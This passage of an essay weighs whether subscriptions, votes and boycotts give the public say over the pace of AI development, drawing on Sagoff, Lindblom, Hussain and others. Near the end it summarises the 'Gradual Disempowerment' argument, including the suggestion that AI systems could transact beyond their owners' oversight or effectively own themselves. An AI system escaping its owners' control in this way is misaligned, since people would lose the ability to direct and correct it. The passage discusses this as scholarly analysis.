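Equal incomes would not remove every difference between buying and voting. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), the philosopher Mark Sagoff argued that people have different preferences as consumers and as citizens. He asked his students about Disney's plan for a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Nearly all thought it would be wrong to build the resort, but many would have liked to ski there, and ticket sales would have reflected only that wish.

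Buchanan similarly noticed that a man could vote for the prohibition of alcohol and still visit his bootlegger without feeling inconsistent, because people think more about their values when they choose for a whole group. Even a selfish person may vote differently from how he buys, because a vote can change what everyone does. For example, a shopkeeper may put up a billboard to keep up with his rivals and still vote to ban billboards.

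A programmer may pay for the fastest coding agent because her colleagues use it, yet support a law that would slow every lab down. Her subscription helps fund a pace of development she opposes. Many of the Americans who told Quinnipiac they wanted more regulation of AI may be in her position.

But people's votes can also be a poor guide to what they value, because voters don't directly pay for their choices. Suppose a law would cost the programmer $500 a year, and her vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding whether it passes. Voting for it costs her, on average, 0.005 cents a year, so she can easily support something that sounds noble without considering whether it is worth $500 to her. Buchanan thought it very hard to tell whether such a vote reflects concern for others or a failure to consider the cost.

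The same low cost makes it easy for shareholders who care only slightly about strangers to vote for a precaution. But it also makes it easy to vote carelessly, so although Sagoff's argument shows that subscriptions are weak evidence of what people want for society, it doesn't prove that a ballot would produce better decisions about AI.

### Minorities and shared decisions

In *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), the economist Joel Waldfogel disputed the claim that markets serve minorities well. A bakery can make a few special loaves because each batch costs little to set up. When a product has high fixed costs, a company needs many buyers to cover them, and people with unusual tastes may go without. Waldfogel found, for example, that American cities with larger Black populations had more radio stations aimed at Black listeners.

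If adapting and testing a model for a particular language costs a lab $30 million a year, the lab needs 125,000 subscribers paying $240 each to break even. A language with only 100,000 potential subscribers gets no model, even though each of them would pay as much as an English speaker. A language with many speakers can also go without a model if too few of them can afford to subscribe. Albertsen (2022) notes in *Democratic Ethical Consumption and Social Justice* that drug companies earn more by developing medicines for people who can pay well, while many people in low-income countries lack essential medicines.

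Defenders of markets can reply that AI should make it cheaper to serve small groups. A lab that has trained a general model may be able to adapt it to another language for far less than $30 million. Minorities can also lose out when elections decide, and 100,000 people in a country of 50 million might never persuade a legislature to subsidise their language.

Waldfogel's objection is much stronger when everyone has to live with the same decision. When Buchanan claimed that nobody overrules a shopper's dollar, he assumed that companies could produce in small amounts. He accepted that when they can't, a buyer may lose out if too few people share her wants. He also observed that group decisions are often all or nothing, and that markets can't make many of them.

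The pace of AI development is a decision of this kind. A customer can choose which chatbot to buy, but not how fast the whole industry moves. If the people who want slower development spend less than those who want it faster, they lose, as an outvoted minority does in an election, except that they could lose even if they were the majority.

### How markets limit what voters can choose

People who can't slow the industry through what they buy might try to do it by voting. But the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in "The Market as Prison" (1982) that markets also restrict what democracies can do. Governments can't simply order companies to invest or hire, so they have to offer inducements. A reform that makes business less profitable automatically brings a punishment, such as unemployment or a weak economy, as Farrelly explains in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007). For example,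 doubling the minimum wage overnight might appeal to some voters, but no party would do it if it caused massive job losses.

A country that made labs test every model for a year might lose data centres to a neighbour that required only a month. Its politicians might therefore never propose the rule, even if most voters wanted it. They would already know that voters blame them for unemployment, so no company would have to threaten them.

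Lindblom also thought it naive that consumers ultimately decide what companies do. According to Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, he argued that business leaders make many far-reaching decisions that neither the market nor consumers force on them. A lab's decision to automate its own research could be one of these.

Lost jobs do real harm, and voters ought to take them into account, which is one answer to Lindblom. But the threat of relocation may make the harm look larger than it is. If a data centre moves across a border, one country loses the jobs and the other gains them, so the world may lose very little. Two countries could avoid the problem by agreeing on the same rule, though such an agreement is hard to reach.

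The historian Robert Hessen criticised Lindblom from the opposite direction. Replying to Lindblom's earlier book *Politics and Markets*, in a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), he argued that if voters decided everything, a majority could suppress private choice as thoroughly as a dictator. This is a good reason not to put every purchase to a vote, but a weak objection to limiting how fast labs develop AI, because customers could still choose any chatbot on sale.

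The market does not prevent all reform. California passed its law on AI auditors even though OpenAI has its headquarters there. But the law leaves audits voluntary, so it is a weak test of Lindblom's argument.

### Prices as a form of government

The philosopher Waheed Hussain made a broader complaint in *Living with the Invisible Hand* (2023), which Arthur Ripstein and Nicholas Vrousalis edited after his death. He argued that markets govern people much as states do and need a similar justification. Changes in prices and wages draw people into particular kinds of work and consumption, whatever they think of the overall result.

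A translator may believe AI is advancing too fast. But if her competitors use it to halve their prices, she has to use it too or lose clients, and the money she pays a lab helps AI advance further. According to Hodgson, Hussain thought an economic system that directs people this way is authoritarian unless it meets three conditions. It must respond to every value that matters, including fairness, the environment and human rights as well as efficiency. People must be able to see why it is justified, and have good reason to trust it.

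Hodgson thinks this goes too far. The translator still has a choice, even if she dislikes the options, and those options partly reflect what other people want. Her clients have a legitimate interest in cheaper translations. No large society could give every citizen a veto over its economy, and laws also bind people who disagree with them.

He suggests paying more attention to the specific powers that market rules give to people such as chief executives and hedge fund managers. Focusing on these powers seems a more useful way to object to how labs make decisions. The translator can't reasonably expect millions of clients to justify their preference for low prices, but she can ask why a few managers are allowed to decide how much of her profession to automate. Hussain doubted that outside regulation would be enough to control such powers, and wanted workers' representatives to oversee management.

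### Do boycotts bypass democracy?

People who boycott a lab do make a judgement about where AI is heading, but Hussain had doubts about them too, and in a 2012 article he asked whether ethical consumerism was a form of vigilantism. Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* gives an example: if consumers may press companies to treat animals better, may they also press pharmacies to stop stocking the morning-after pill?

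Albertsen quotes Hussain's six conditions for using buying power to bring about social change. In simplified form, they are:

1. Nobody loses basic liberties.
2. The campaign pursues a reasonable idea of the common good.
3. The formal democratic process has not already dealt with the issue.
4. A suitably representative and deliberative process guides the campaign.
5. That process produces standards and arguments that could form the basis of future laws.
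6. The campaign aims to raise awareness and, if necessary, get the issue onto the legislature's agenda.

QuitGPT's campaign over OpenAI's Pentagon contract probably met the first two conditions. Whether it met the third depends on whether existing surveillance laws had already settled the matter. It probably failed the fourth, because there is little sign that its organisers gave a say to people who supported the contract.

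The philosopher Nicole Hassoun rejects the last four conditions, according to Albertsen. She argues that a legislature may have dealt with an issue badly, and that a more inclusive process can produce a worse result. Critics of the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable wood, say including logging companies has hindered its environmental aims. Albertsen replies that those companies represent their own interests, so including them doesn't make the process democratic. He would accept a weaker rule that gives priority to democratic decisions when they are at least as effective as consumer pressure, or when nobody knows which would work better.

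MacDonald and Barry (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism*, defend "market vigilantism". They see threatening to withhold purchases from wrongdoers as one of many ways people can try to improve the world, alongside political activism and volunteering.

Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, object that Hussain exempts people who buy for ordinary reasons, such as price, from democratic standards. They call this position incoherent, and spending on AI suggests why. A company that moves $10 million to a cheaper model affects a lab much more than 1,000 subscribers who cancel a total of $240,000 a year over surveillance. It seems odd to hold only the subscribers to those standards.

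Fink and Schubert's objection seems right, and most people would probably accept that customers may leave a company they consider dangerous. But even a fully justified boycott isn't a decision by society as a whole. Someone with ten subscriptions has ten times as many to cancel as someone with one, and someone with none can't take part by cancelling. *Political consumer activism and democratic legitimacy* (2014) describes a common worry that such campaigns illegitimately turn market power into political power.

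### What happens if people earn less

All these arguments take it for granted that people will have money to spend. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove that source of influence without ever seizing power. The economic part of their argument has four steps:

1. Companies serve people because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working.
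2. AI becomes able to do most work better or more cheaply than people can.
3. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and people's spending power shrinks with them.
4. Spending shifts towards the owners of AI and towards AI systems, and companies serve them instead.

The first step describes the present economy fairly well. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. In Kulveit and colleagues' example, someone in a rich country can buy coffee without anyone having to campaign for it, because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living and she has earned the money to pay them.

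The second step is a forecast by Kulveit and colleagues that competition will push companies to replace staff with AI, because companies can copy an AI system and run it without rest. Earlier machines mostly took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do, and AI can increasingly do both. People also have less reason to learn a skill they expect AI to take over, which makes companies more dependent on AI.

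*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stops improving before it can replace most workers, wages may keep up with the rest of the economy. Workers' share of income did not collapse after electricity and computers spread, which is some reason to doubt that it will collapse now. But that history is weaker evidence about a technology that could do nearly every kind of mental work.

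Wages might also rise before they fall, as they do in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present. The following figures are invented, but show how the third step could work:

| | Today | Partial automation | Nearly full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | $100 | $300 | $1,000 |
| Wages as a share of income | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Total wages | $60 | $120 | $50 |

Partial automation doubles workers' pay, so they have little reason to complain, although their share of total income has already fallen by a third. In the last column, they earn only slightly less than today but receive a twentieth of total income. A strike would achieve little by then, and a boycott would take away a much smaller part of most companies' sales than it would today.

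Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for people losing influence over what the economy produces, even though they may remain well off. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford basic necessities. That could happen if companies running AI bid up the price of land and energy.

The same change would affect who has influence over the labs. If a company increased its AI spending from $10 million to $100 million a year while subscriptions stayed at $20 a month, its money would count as much as that of about 417,000 subscribers.

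### Who would own the income from AI?

Governments could tax the income from AI and give the money to everyone. In the last column, $950 goes to people other than workers. A 20% tax on it would raise $190 and bring workers' total income to $240, four times what they earn today. But they would have only 24% of all income, compared with 60% now. Restoring their 60% share would take a tax of about 58%. Redistribution could therefore protect people's standard of living much more easily than their influence as buyers.

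People would keep their votes even if they lost their wages, so they could in principle demand the higher tax. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would remain as responsive, because a state funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens' work and so has less reason to represent them. Lindblom's argument also applies here, because companies could respond to a 58% tax by moving abroad.

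Norway is somewhat reassuring, since it taxes oil companies heavily and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy long before it found oil, and oil companies can't take the oil fields with them if they leave.

A second solution is for workers to own more of the capital. If everyone held an equal share of the companies that profit from AI, they would gain in dividends what they lost in wages, and their spending power would become more equal. Partial ownership would help less. If the workers in the table owned 30% of the capital throughout, their income would rise from $72 to $335, but their share of all income would fall from 72% to about 34%. They would have to own about 71% of the capital to keep their 72% share. Pension funds spread ownership somewhat, but many people own no shares at all.

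An economist might also object that spending can't shift to machines. Under present law, an AI system can't own anything, so every dollar it earns belongs to a person, a company or some other legal owner. Spending could move from workers to shareholders, but people would still own the money.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that ownership may not give people much control. AI systems could buy and invest too quickly, and on too large a scale, for their owners to check. They also suggest that some systems may effectively own themselves. The first worry is more plausible, since companies already delegate trading and logistics to algorithms. An owner can still withdraw her money if she notices results she dislikes and has a better place to invest it.

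But human ownership would not be enough to make the representation premise true. If most of the income from AI went to a few shareholders, people would still direct the economy, but those few would have the power of Mr. Moneybags, and nearly everyone else would be in the poet's position.
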